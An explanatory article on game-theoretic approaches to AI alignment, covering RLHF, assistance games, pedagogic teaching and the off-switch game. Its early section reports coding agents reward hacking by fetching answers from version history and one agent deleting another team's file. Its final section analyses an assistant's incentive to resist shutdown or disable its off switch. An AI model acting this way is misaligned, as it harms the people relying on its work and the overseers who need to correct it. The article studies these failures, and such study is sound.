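# Game-Theoretic Approaches to Aligning AI Systems with Human Values

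## What problem are these games meant to solve?

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people want. Game theory applies to alignment because a person and an AI system resemble two players with unequal knowledge. The person knows roughly what would count as a good result, but the system does not. Researchers use games to model how the system might learn this from the person, and what happens when the people it learns from disagree or have reasons not to be fully truthful.

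A system that optimises an objective will optimise whatever objective its designers gave it, mistakes included, and nobody knows how to write down everything that people care about. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He warned that if a machine acts too fast for anyone to interrupt, we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In one of his examples, a factory programmed for maximum productivity makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped months earlier. Wiener also made a more general point, closer to game theory, that when two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" work towards a common purpose with incomplete communication about it, we should expect unsatisfactory results.

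The best-known example of the problem is a vacuum cleaner. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, imagined a designer who scores a cleaning agent by the amount of dirt it cleans up. A clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells the example with a robot whose optimal behaviour is to dump and clean up the same dirt repeatedly. If the robot earns one point per gram and the floor holds 50 grams of dirt, cleaning the floor once earns 50 points. Dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again earns another 50 each time. Russell and Norvig add that the designer really wants to measure how clean the floor is, which is harder than weighing dirt.

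Present-day systems do much the same with software. Developers train coding models by rewarding them when a program passes its tests, and *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that on hard problems the models often obtain the answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this reward hacking. Even in an environment where the answer could not leak, nearly every model tested went looking for it, for instance in the project's version history. In the reward-hacking test of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case from those tests in which an agent told to free up space in a shared file store did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using.

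### Specification, elicitation and pursuit

The word "alignment" is used for three different tasks. Specifying values means stating the objective in a form that a machine can optimise. Eliciting values means getting people to reveal what they want, through words, demonstrations, comparisons or votes. The third task is getting a trained system to pursue the objective, which is separate because a model can receive a clear instruction and still do something else.

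Failures of specification and failures of pursuit may not be entirely separate. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models to solve a set of cybersecurity challenges legitimately. Under the strictest wording, which listed the prohibited behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. These may not be purely failures of pursuit. Gui suggests that the coding models learned a shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. If that is right, what later looked like disobedience began as a failure of specification, because training rewarded passing the tests however the model managed it.

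Game theory mainly addresses specification and elicitation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their problem with the economist's problem of motivating an employee who has their own desires. In AI, they argue, misalignment comes entirely from a gap in information, since designers who could characterise the correct reward function could program it in. That is a strong assumption for language models, and Kouremetis's numbers are a reason to doubt it. But even if designers could make a system reliably pursue a given goal, they would still need to determine what that goal should be, which is the problem these games address.

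### Decisions in sequence

Much of the mathematics uses the Markov decision process, or MDP, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) lists its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A policy specifies how to choose an action in each state, possibly at random. Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards.

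Writing text can be described this way. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the transition appends that token to the text. For example, "The color of the sky" becomes "The color of the sky is", then "The color of the sky is blue". Sun and van der Schaar point out that the reward is missing. No formula scores a finished answer for helpfulness, so the reward has to come from data about people.

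In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), part of the state is hidden from the decision-maker, who sees only clues about it. The decision-maker therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden part, and updates it as clues arrive. The hidden part might be the dirt in the next room or what the person wants. In the second case, asking a question can be worthwhile solely for what the decision-maker learns from the answer.

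### Learning a reward from behaviour

Two established methods fill in the missing reward, and they are the natural comparison for game-theoretic approaches. Both are forms of reward learning, which estimates a reward function from human data and then optimises it.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. An IRL algorithm takes a record of what somebody did in each state, usually together with a model of how the environment responds. It then finds a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense, assuming the person acted optimally or nearly so. Driving is the usual example. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that it is hard to write down exactly how a driver should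 trade off different considerations, so they assume the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features and work from demonstrations instead.

IRL rarely identifies a unique reward function. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any driver's behavior. IRL algorithms therefore need some further rule for choosing among the candidates. Even a correct inference leaves open what the machine should do with it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning and correctly infers that the person wants coffee. The robot's goal should be for the person to have coffee, rather than to get coffee for itself.

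IRL is still used for language models. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) train a small classifier to tell expert answers from a language model's own, using only a handful of features of each answer. The classifier yields an explicit reward, which they use to rank the model's answers or to train the model further.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

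In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two answers is better instead of having to write the ideal one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text, train it to imitate good example answers, and then collect comparisons. In one of the tutorial's examples, a student asks how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite acknowledgement with a reasonable explanation, while the other suggests saying you were busy, since professors have to deal with it. A labeller prefers the polite answer, and the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer together become one data point.

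To turn such choices into numbers, RLHF assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer y to a prompt x has a reward score r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)])).

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring A equal the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance of preferring A, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the labeller perceives each answer's score plus a random error and picks whichever looks higher. The formula follows exactly if the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. The model therefore treats every inconsistency in the data as noise around a single score, whether the cause was a tired labeller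 or two labellers who want different things.

The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts it to maximise the average log-probability that the formula assigns to the choices people made. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding five points to every answer's score changes none of them. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and someone has to fix one answer's score by convention.

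In the last step the developers optimise the language model against the reward model, with a penalty for drifting from where it started. Write π₀ for the starting model and π for the model in training. The objective is

average reward under π − β × KL(π, π₀),

where the KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over answers that π produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π favours answers that π₀ would seldom give. The number β sets how much drift costs. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, explain the penalty as a way to stabilise learning and preserve the model's existing ability to follow instructions. The best policy has a neat form: π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

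Suppose the starting model gives the polite advice 20% of the time and the rude advice 80%, and the polite answer scores two points higher. With β = 1, the trained model is polite about 65% of the time. This rises to 93% with β = 0.5 and falls to 29% with β = 4. So the final behaviour depends on the human comparisons, but also on the starting model and the penalty β, which the labellers did not choose.

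### A game over a thermostat

IRL and RLHF treat the person as a source of data, drawing statistical inferences from their demonstrations or labels. But people choose what to show and say, and their choices may depend on how they expect the machine to respond. The problem is a game when this dependence matters.

Two colleagues, Ana and Ben, share an office. Ana likes it at 20 degrees and Ben at 24. Each reports a preferred temperature from 16 to 28 to a thermostat, which sets the room to the average of the two reports. Ana and Ben are the players. Their ideal temperatures are private information because the thermostat cannot observe them. Their payoffs are numbers that measure how well each outcome suits them; here, a player loses one point for every degree between the room and their ideal. The averaging rule is a mechanism, a rule that turns people's reports into an outcome (some mechanisms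 also set payments). In the table, each player either tells the truth or exaggerates, and Ana's payoff comes first.

| | Ben reports 24 (true) | Ben reports 28 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana reports 20 (true) | Room at 22: −2, −2 | Room at 24: −4, 0 |
| Ana reports 16 | Room at 20: 0, −4 | Room at 22: −2, −2 |

A best response is the policy that earns a player the most, given the others' policies. If Ben tells the truth, Ana gets −2 by being honest and 0 by reporting 16. If Ben exaggerates, she gets −4 by being honest and −2 by reporting 16. Either way, her best response is to exaggerate, and the same is true for Ben. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others. The only equilibrium in the table is the bottom right cell, where both exaggerate.

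The room ends up at 22 degrees, the same temperature that honest reports would have produced. But a system that took the reports at face value would conclude that Ana wants 16 degrees and Ben wants 28, and would set the temperature accordingly the next time one of them was alone in the office. This is a failure of elicitation, and collecting more reports of the same kind would not fix it. Economists call a mechanism strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting, and averaging is not strategyproof. Even if both reports were honest, there would still be a question of specification, because someone would have to explain why the average is the right target for two people who disagree.

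Equilibrium analysis assumes that players find their best responses. In the same 1960 article, Wiener doubted that this describes any contest that matters. He wrote that Nelson won by judging the actual limits of the fleets against him, and that he would have doomed himself to a long and possibly losing conflict if he had assumed the enemy would play as well as possible. This doubt hardly matters for a two-by-two table, but it matters a lot when a person is dealing with a system they do not understand.

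### What "cooperative" means here, and three kinds of game

Ana and Ben exaggerate because they want different things. Two players with identical payoffs don't have that motive, but they still have private information, and one may still have to work out what the other knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their game cooperative because the human and the robot receive the same reward. The term can be confusing because "cooperative game theory" usually means the study of which coalitions form when players can make binding agreements, and how the members divide the gains. An alignment game with identical payoffs doesn't require coalitions or binding agreements.

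Researchers have used game theory in three main ways. The first is a game between a human and an assistant who share a goal that only the human knows, now usually called an assistance game. The second is a game between two policies that each try to produce the answer people prefer, which can work without a single reward score. In the third, the players are people who report their preferences to a mechanism and may, like Ana and Ben, have reasons to misreport them. Cai and colleagues, who survey the field, caution that the formal guarantees hold only under stated assumptions and are stronger for learning from preferences than for much of the work on social interaction. Games for debate or stress-testing, in which one model criticises or attacks another, are meant to improve accuracy and robustness rather than to elicit values.

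## How does an assistance game work?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the assistance game in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. It is a Markov decision process with two players, a human and an assistant, who share a reward that depends on information only the human has. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with a cooking game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and the assistant helps to cook without knowing which.

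| Part | Meaning | In the cooking game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | The states of the world, which both players see | How many units of each ingredient are ready |
| A_H and A_R | The actions open to the human and to the assistant (R is for "robot") | Prepare one unit of bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The new units join those already there |
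| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameters θ | Sandwich or soup |
| r | The reward for each state and pair of actions, given θ | 1 if the meal the human wants is ready, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | The distribution that the starting state and θ come from | Nothing ready, each meal equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor | How much a later meal is worth compared with an earlier one |

The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn from P₀, and θ stays the same throughout. Only the human sees θ, but both the human and the assistant know P₀ and therefore how likely each θ was. At each step, both players observe the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. They then both receive the reward r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) and see each other's action, and the world moves to its next state.

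The reward counts towards the assistant's score, but the assistant's policy can depend only on past states and actions, not on past rewards. An assistant that could see its rewards might work out θ without the human. Instead, it has to learn about θ from what the human does. Malik and colleagues also assume that the human cannot just say "soup". This assumption represents the difficulty people have in stating what they want.

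The definition doesn't require the human to teach or the assistant to learn, but both improve the outcome. Suppose the assistant starts with bread, which both recipes need. If the human prepares meat, a sensible move for someone cooking alone, the assistant still can't tell which meal to finish. If the human instead prepares bread for a sandwich or tomatoes for soup, the assistant knows what to do next and the meal is ready after two rounds. The human has a reason to pick the informative ingredient because a better-informed assistant is more useful.

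*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier model, the hidden-goal MDP. A user picks a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find on a computer, and then takes turns with an assistant that sees everything except the goal. This amounts to a set of MDPs, one per goal, with the assistant unsure which one it is in. In two game-like environments, people had substantially less to do when the assistant helped them. But the user's policy is a fixed part of the model. It gives the probability of each action in each state for each goal, and although it need not be a good policy, it cannot depend on what the assistant has understood so far. The user is in effect a part of the environment that provides clues about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the hidden goal but made the human a player, who can take the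 assistant's likely reaction into account.

### One planner for two players

Finding the best pair of policies is easier in an assistance game than it usually is when partners share a reward but see different things. Each partner generally has to keep track of what the other may have seen, what the other believes about that, and so on. In an assistance game, the only private information is θ, which the human learns once, at the start.

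Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see and gives orders before each step. The coordinator tells the assistant what to do, but because it doesn't know θ, it gives the human a decision rule that lists what to do for each possible θ, such as "tomatoes if you want soup, bread if you want a sandwich". The human then follows the line that matches θ. A coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies this way. The players can also reproduce any coordinator, since each can privately work out what the coordinator would have ordered. The best coordinator therefore achieves the same reward as the best pair of policies.

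The coordinator is a single decision-maker facing a POMDP whose hidden state is the world state together with θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. The cooking game has 27 world states (zero, one or two units of each of three ingredients) and two meals, so it has 54 hidden states, however long the players cook. In the general problem, the hidden state would also have to include everything each player had privately observed, which grows at every step.

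Some of the difficulty shifts to the number of orders the coordinator must choose from. With four options and two meals, the human has 4² = 16 possible decision rules, and pairing each with one of the assistant's four actions gives 64 orders. With ten meals the number passes four million, which is why large games take a lot of computation to solve.

A standard result about POMDPs is that an optimal policy needs to know only the current belief, and here the one thing to hold beliefs about is θ. If two different histories leave the same food on the counter and the same odds of soup, the best thing to do next is the same after both. So there is an optimal pair in which the assistant acts only on the current state and its belief, and the human acts on those and θ. The assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

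new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability that a human with that θ would have done this.

The last factor comes from the human's policy. An assistant that models the human's choices incorrectly will draw the wrong conclusions, even if it calculates perfectly.

The coordinator programs both players, which is a serious obstacle because nobody can program the human. The optimal pair of policies is the best the human and the robot could do if they agreed on everything before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both sides "clearly infeasible in reality", but suggest the optimal pair might still help in training people to be better teachers.

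A game may also have several optimal pairs. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The blue button can stand for either object, as long as both players use the same convention. If the human follows one convention and the assistant the other, the human gets the wrong object every time.

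The human and the assistant can settle into a bad convention that neither has any reason to leave. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, proves this with an example in which a human demonstrates a task that several routes solve equally well. The assistant must later decide whether to enter a region containing lava, without knowing whether the human likes or hates lava. If the human picks among the good routes at random and the assistant ignores the choice, each policy is a best response to the other. The human gains nothing by signalling a preference that the assistant will ignore, and the assistant can't learn the preference from a random choice. Both would do better if the human used one route to signal that lava is fine and another to signal that the assistant should avoid it.

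### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a two-move game to show that a person who wants the assistant to learn should sometimes depart from the optimal behaviour that IRL assumes.

The human and the assistant make office supplies. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items: two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The assistant watches, then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips, and the game ends.

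The assistant will get no more evidence about θ, and the value of a batch is linear in θ, so the expected value of any batch depends only on the average θ under the assistant's belief. The assistant should therefore act as if θ equaled that average.

A greedy human considers only their own two items. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. Staples are best when θ is below 0.5, and paperclips are best when it is above. One of each is best only at exactly 0.5, where all three options tie.

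An assistant that expects a greedy human will infer from two staples that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the assistant makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if the human makes two paperclips. If the human makes one of each, the assistant infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, while 90 of either are worth 45.

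A human who sees this coming should count the assistant's output as well:

| Human makes | Assistant replies with | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

The human should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554). Above the lower value, one of each beats two staples because 51 > 92(1 − θ). Below the upper value, it beats two paperclips because 51 > 92θ. At θ = 0.49, for example, making one of each instead of two staples earns 0.02 points less on the human's own move but raises the total from 46.92 to 51.

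The assistant has no reason to change its replies once the human behaves this way. Choosing one of each still implies an average θ of 0.5, and a one-sided choice now implies a slightly more extreme value than before. The two policies are therefore best responses to each other. The greedy policy is not a best response to the assistant, even though the assistant was built for greedy humans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that demonstrating expertly is not, in general, the best way to teach, and that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption that they demonstrate expertly.

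The two can differ, but in this example the difference is tiny. Averaged over all values of θ, the human and the assistant earn 69 points when the human is greedy and about 69.27 when the human teaches. If the assistant knew θ from the start, they would earn only 69.28.

### Teaching a robot its way around

The gain was much larger in a simulated navigation task that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran on a grid. For the first half of each game, the human steers a robot while the assistant watches. Then the robot starts again from a random square and the assistant steers. The reward for a square is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, and θ is the list of weights. Each feature fades with distance from some point on the map. The assistant estimates θ with maximum-entropy IRL, which treats better routes as exponentially more likely.

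The experiment compared two simulated demonstrators. The expert takes the route with the highest reward. The instructive demonstrator also considers what the assistant will infer. It works out how much of each feature the assistant would expect to see if it knew the true θ, and then picks the route that maximises

reward along the route − η × (distance between the route's feature totals and the expected ones)².

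The number η sets how much weight teaching gets. On one map with two good areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the assistant learned little beyond that area's location. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas, which gave the assistant a much more accurate estimate of the map.

The researchers drew 500 random values of θ and tested both demonstrators on each. Their main measure was regret, the reward the assistant loses by optimising its estimate of θ instead of the true value. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the averages:

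| | Expert demonstration | Instructive demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 features | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 features | 16.1 | 4.3 |

Teaching removes about 98% of the regret with 3 features and about 73% with 10, presumably because one route can convey only a limited amount of information.

It also matters how rational the assistant assumes the human is. If it expects random steering, it learns nothing from the route. If it expects perfect steering, many values of θ have the same perfect route, so the human can't show the assistant which of them is right. Regret was lowest in between, when the assistant allowed for some error, because the human could then also convey information through routes other than the best one.

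No people took part in this experiment. The instructive demonstrator was a program that knew which algorithm the assistant used, which a real person would rarely know. The results are therefore better evidence of what good teaching could achieve than of what users will do.

### Pedagogic humans, pragmatic assistants

In the grid example, only the human adapted. The assistant still treated each route as an expert's, even though the human had chosen it to teach. An assistant that knows it is being taught can learn more from the same behaviour. Fisac and colleagues call a human pedagogic when they choose actions partly for what those actions will convey, and an assistant pragmatic when it interprets the actions with this in mind. The term "pragmatic" comes from the study of language, where a pragmatic listener considers why the speaker chose those words over others.

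They illustrate this with another cooking game, in which the human wants soup but the assistant starts out believing the human wants salad. On the second turn, the human waits instead of adding spinach. A literal assistant, which assumes the human acts without considering what the assistant will learn, fails to work out what the human wants. A pragmatic assistant sees the same actions but reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup and finishes the meal.

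The best way to teach depends on how the assistant interprets actions, which depends on how it expects the human to teach, which depends on how the human expects the assistant to interpret them, and so on indefinitely. Fisac and colleagues end this regress by looking for a fixed point, a way of teaching and a way of interpreting that are consistent with each other. They also drop the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. The human in their model chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where value is the team's expected reward after that action. A high β means the human makes few mistakes, and β = 0 means the human chooses at random.

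With four recipes and a fairly reliable teacher (β = 5), the pedagogic human and pragmatic assistant cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for standard IRL. With an erratic teacher (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%. Teaching seems to help much more when the teacher is reliable, at least for simulated teachers who follow the theory.

### A limit on what plain inference can learn

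Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, replace the fixed point with a chain of four models, each of which reasons about the one before:

- H0 is a human who acts as if alone.
- R1 is an assistant that interprets every action as H0's. This is ordinary IRL.
- H2 is a human who predicts how R1 will react and chooses accordingly.
- R3 is an assistant that interprets every action as H2's.

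H2 is pedagogic and R3 is pragmatic. The paper compares R1 with R3 in a block-building game. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other, and two more will complete either a wide shape or a tall one. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall one needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the first block, then the assistant sees it and places the second. Each block adds a point if it belongs in the shape the human wants and subtracts a point if it doesn't.

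Let b be the assistant's initial belief that the human wants the wide shape, and suppose the human places a block at the side. H0 would always do that for the wide shape. For the tall shape H0 has two equally good moves and would choose the side half the time. Bayes' rule then gives R1 a belief in the wide shape of

b / [b + ½(1 − b)] = 2b / (1 + b).

This upper limit already assumes that H0 never makes a mistake, so the human cannot raise it by being more careful. Lazarski (2026) had already proved in an undergraduate thesis, *One Step to Alignment*, that treating the human as acting in isolation puts a hard bound on what an assistant can infer.

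The ceiling matters most when the assistant starts out with the wrong idea. R1 will put the last block at the side only if its belief in the wide shape is above one half, and 2b/(1 + b) is above one half only when b is above 1/3. Suppose b is 0.2 and the human wants the wide shape. If the human puts a block at the side, R1's belief rises only to one third, so R1 puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human puts a block on top, R1 adds one at the side and again completes the tall shape, because H0 would put a block on top only for that shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call R1 incorrigible in this situation, meaning that the human has no way to correct it.

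To see how H2 and R3 escape, suppose b is still 0.2 and R1 chooses its moves with some noise (β = 1 in the formula above). After a side block, R1 favours the tall shape but still adds a second side block about 34% of the time. After a top block, R1 is certain of the tall shape and wrongly adds another top block only 12% of the time. For the tall shape, H2 averages 1.76 points by starting on top and 1.32 by starting at the side, because the top block leaves R1 in less doubt. For the wide shape, H2 averages 0.68 by starting at the side and −0.24 by starting on top. So H2 has a different best first move for each shape, where H0 had a tie. R3 can therefore infer from a side block that the human wants the wide shape. As H2 approaches perfect rationality, R3 becomes certain of this, whatever the value of b.

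The argument depends on H2 imagining an R1 that makes mistakes. An R1 that always took its best action would complete the tall shape after either move, so H2 would have no reason to prefer one move over the other, and the signal would disappear. H2 also has to respond to quite small differences in value. With b = 0.2 in the paper's formulas, R3's belief in the wide shape after a side block is 31% if H2 chooses with β = 1, which is slightly below R1's ceiling, 53% with β = 3, and 95% with β = 10.

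Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning, starting from ordinary IRL, gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game under two conditions. First, each goal must have its own teaching move, which H2 would not choose for any other goal. Second, the team must earn as much reward when using these moves as it would if the assistant had known the goal all along. No pair of policies can earn more than that, so the pair is optimal. The paper calls games that meet both conditions action-separable. The computation needed to check for this property and find the policies grows only in proportion to |Θ| × |A_H| × |A_R|.

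Many games fail these conditions. The paperclip game fails because three possible moves can't identify every θ between 0 and 1, and because a human with θ = 0.49 loses a little reward by making one of each. The coloured buttons game fails because a human acting alone has no use for either button, so R1 learns nothing from a press and H2 has no difference to exploit. The chain can only strengthen a signal that is already present in how people naturally act.

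### When people do not teach

A pragmatic assistant can draw the wrong conclusion if the human isn't teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of an assistant that sees someone walk along a pavement and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. A pedagogic human who knew it was allowed would walk on the grass to show this. A literal human, who is only trying to get somewhere, might take either path. If the assistant starts with equal probabilities for both answers, a literal interpretation of the walk along the pavement gives a two-thirds chance that the grass is forbidden. A pragmatic interpretation gives certainty that it is forbidden, which is wrong if the walker just happened to prefer the pavement that day.

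Milli and Dragan prove that this is the worse of the two possible mistakes. In any game where the players share a payoff, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic human, pragmatic assistant
2. pedagogic human, literal assistant
3. literal human, literal assistant
4. literal human, pragmatic assistant

The proof has three steps. First, the pragmatic assistant is a best response to the pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal one can't improve the result. Second, the pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal assistant as the literal human does, because teaching is meant to help the assistant. Third, the literal assistant is a best response to the literal human, so replacing it with a pragmatic one can't improve the result either. A literal assistant with a pedagogic human therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic assistant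 with a literal human.

They then tried both assistants on recorded behaviour from 60 people in an earlier experiment. The participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, each of which could be safe or could cost points, and the assistant had to infer which colours were which from the path. Some participants were just trying to score. Others knew that another person would watch their path and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn a bonus from that person's points. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant with literal people did significantly worse than the literal assistant with people who were teaching. But the literal assistant also did at least as well as the pragmatic one with the people who were teaching, which is the case that pragmatic assistants are designed for. (The difference there was not statistically significant.)

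This is partly because people who mean to teach don't always do it the way the model predicts. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the participants who were teaching, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the others. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that 70% share of teachers, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%. It would still have outperformed the literal assistant, so real people must depart from the model in other ways that hurt the pragmatic assistant more.

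A more accurate model of the human may not fix this. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic assistant a model that predicted the teachers' behaviour much better, but it inferred their rewards no better. They show why with a small example. Suppose people with one goal often do something that nobody with the other goal ever does. A model that gets the frequency of that action wrong will predict badly, but the assistant will still infer the right goal whenever the action occurs. Inference depends on how the model handles ambiguous actions, which people with either goal might take, and a model can predict well overall while getting the odds of those actions wrong.

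Hadfield-Menell's thesis reports a similar result with simulated cooks. When the human taught the robot, the two made the right meal more than 90% of the time. The rate was about 70% when the human was rational but did not teach, and about 40% when the human did not teach and was also error-prone.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what people do, however accurate its model of them is, and that this gives people more control over the outcome. To test this in their block game, suppose one person in five wants the wide shape and the assistant knows this, so b = 0.2. The literal assistant always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time, whether people teach or not. The pragmatic assistant is always right with people who teach perfectly. With people who don't teach, it still satisfies everyone who wants the wide shape, but it misreads the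 half of those wanting the tall shape who happen to start at the side, so it is right 60% of the time. The pragmatic assistant is therefore right more often on average only if more than half the people teach.

Averages leave out the point of the reply, though. With the literal assistant, one person in five gets the wrong shape and can't correct it, even if they understand exactly how the assistant works, whereas anyone who understands how the pragmatic assistant interprets them can get the shape they want. So the disagreement is largely about whether people would learn how their assistant interprets them, which neither paper tests. Milli and Dragan's participants never saw how an assistant interpreted their paths, and the block game uses formulas in place of real people. Milli and Dragan suspect that simpler assistants may be better because people can teach them more easily. That may be true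 on the coloured tiles, but in the block game people can't correct the simpler assistant.

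## Would an assistant that is unsure of its goal let itself be switched off?

In the block game, a literal assistant could build the wrong shape, and the human had no move that would correct it. People in that position would at least want to be able to switch the assistant off. But an assistant with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

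Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, argue that uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason. Their model is a very small assistance game. The assistant is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

- **Act** at once, without giving the human a chance to intervene. Both players receive U. Disabling the off switch counts as acting.
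- **Wait**, which means proposing the action and letting the human decide. Both receive U if the human allows it and 0 if the human switches the assistant off.
- **Switch itself off**, which gives both players 0.

Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and E for an average under the assistant's belief. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U]. An assistant that doesn't wait will act if E[U] is positive and switch itself off if it is negative, so its best alternative is worth max(E[U], 0). The incentive to wait is the difference:

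Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

Waiting can benefit the assistant only if the human's choice depends on U. If the off switch left the assistant running with the same probability p whatever the action was worth, waiting would be worth pE[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0. The assistant would then have no reason to expose itself to random shutdowns.

### When the human never errs

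If the human is rational, Δ is never negative. The proof takes four steps:

1. A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and switches the assistant off when U is below 0. Waiting therefore always yields the larger of U and 0.
2. The larger of U and 0 is never less than U, so waiting is worth at least E[U] on average.
3. It is never less than 0 either, so waiting is worth at least 0 on average.
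4. Waiting is therefore worth at least max(E[U], 0), which is the value of the best alternative.

If the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better, because it avoids the losses that acting would risk and keeps the gains that switching off would give up.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The incentive to wait is therefore 4 points, which is the average loss the human prevents.

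Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem about the value of information. Free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average, since they can always ignore it. In the example, asking a rational human is as good as looking up U before choosing, since the assistant earns 8 either way.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the action is worth. Waiting yields 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e. This is at least 4 only while e is at most 1/3. The limit falls quickly as the assistant becomes more confident that the action is good:

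| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
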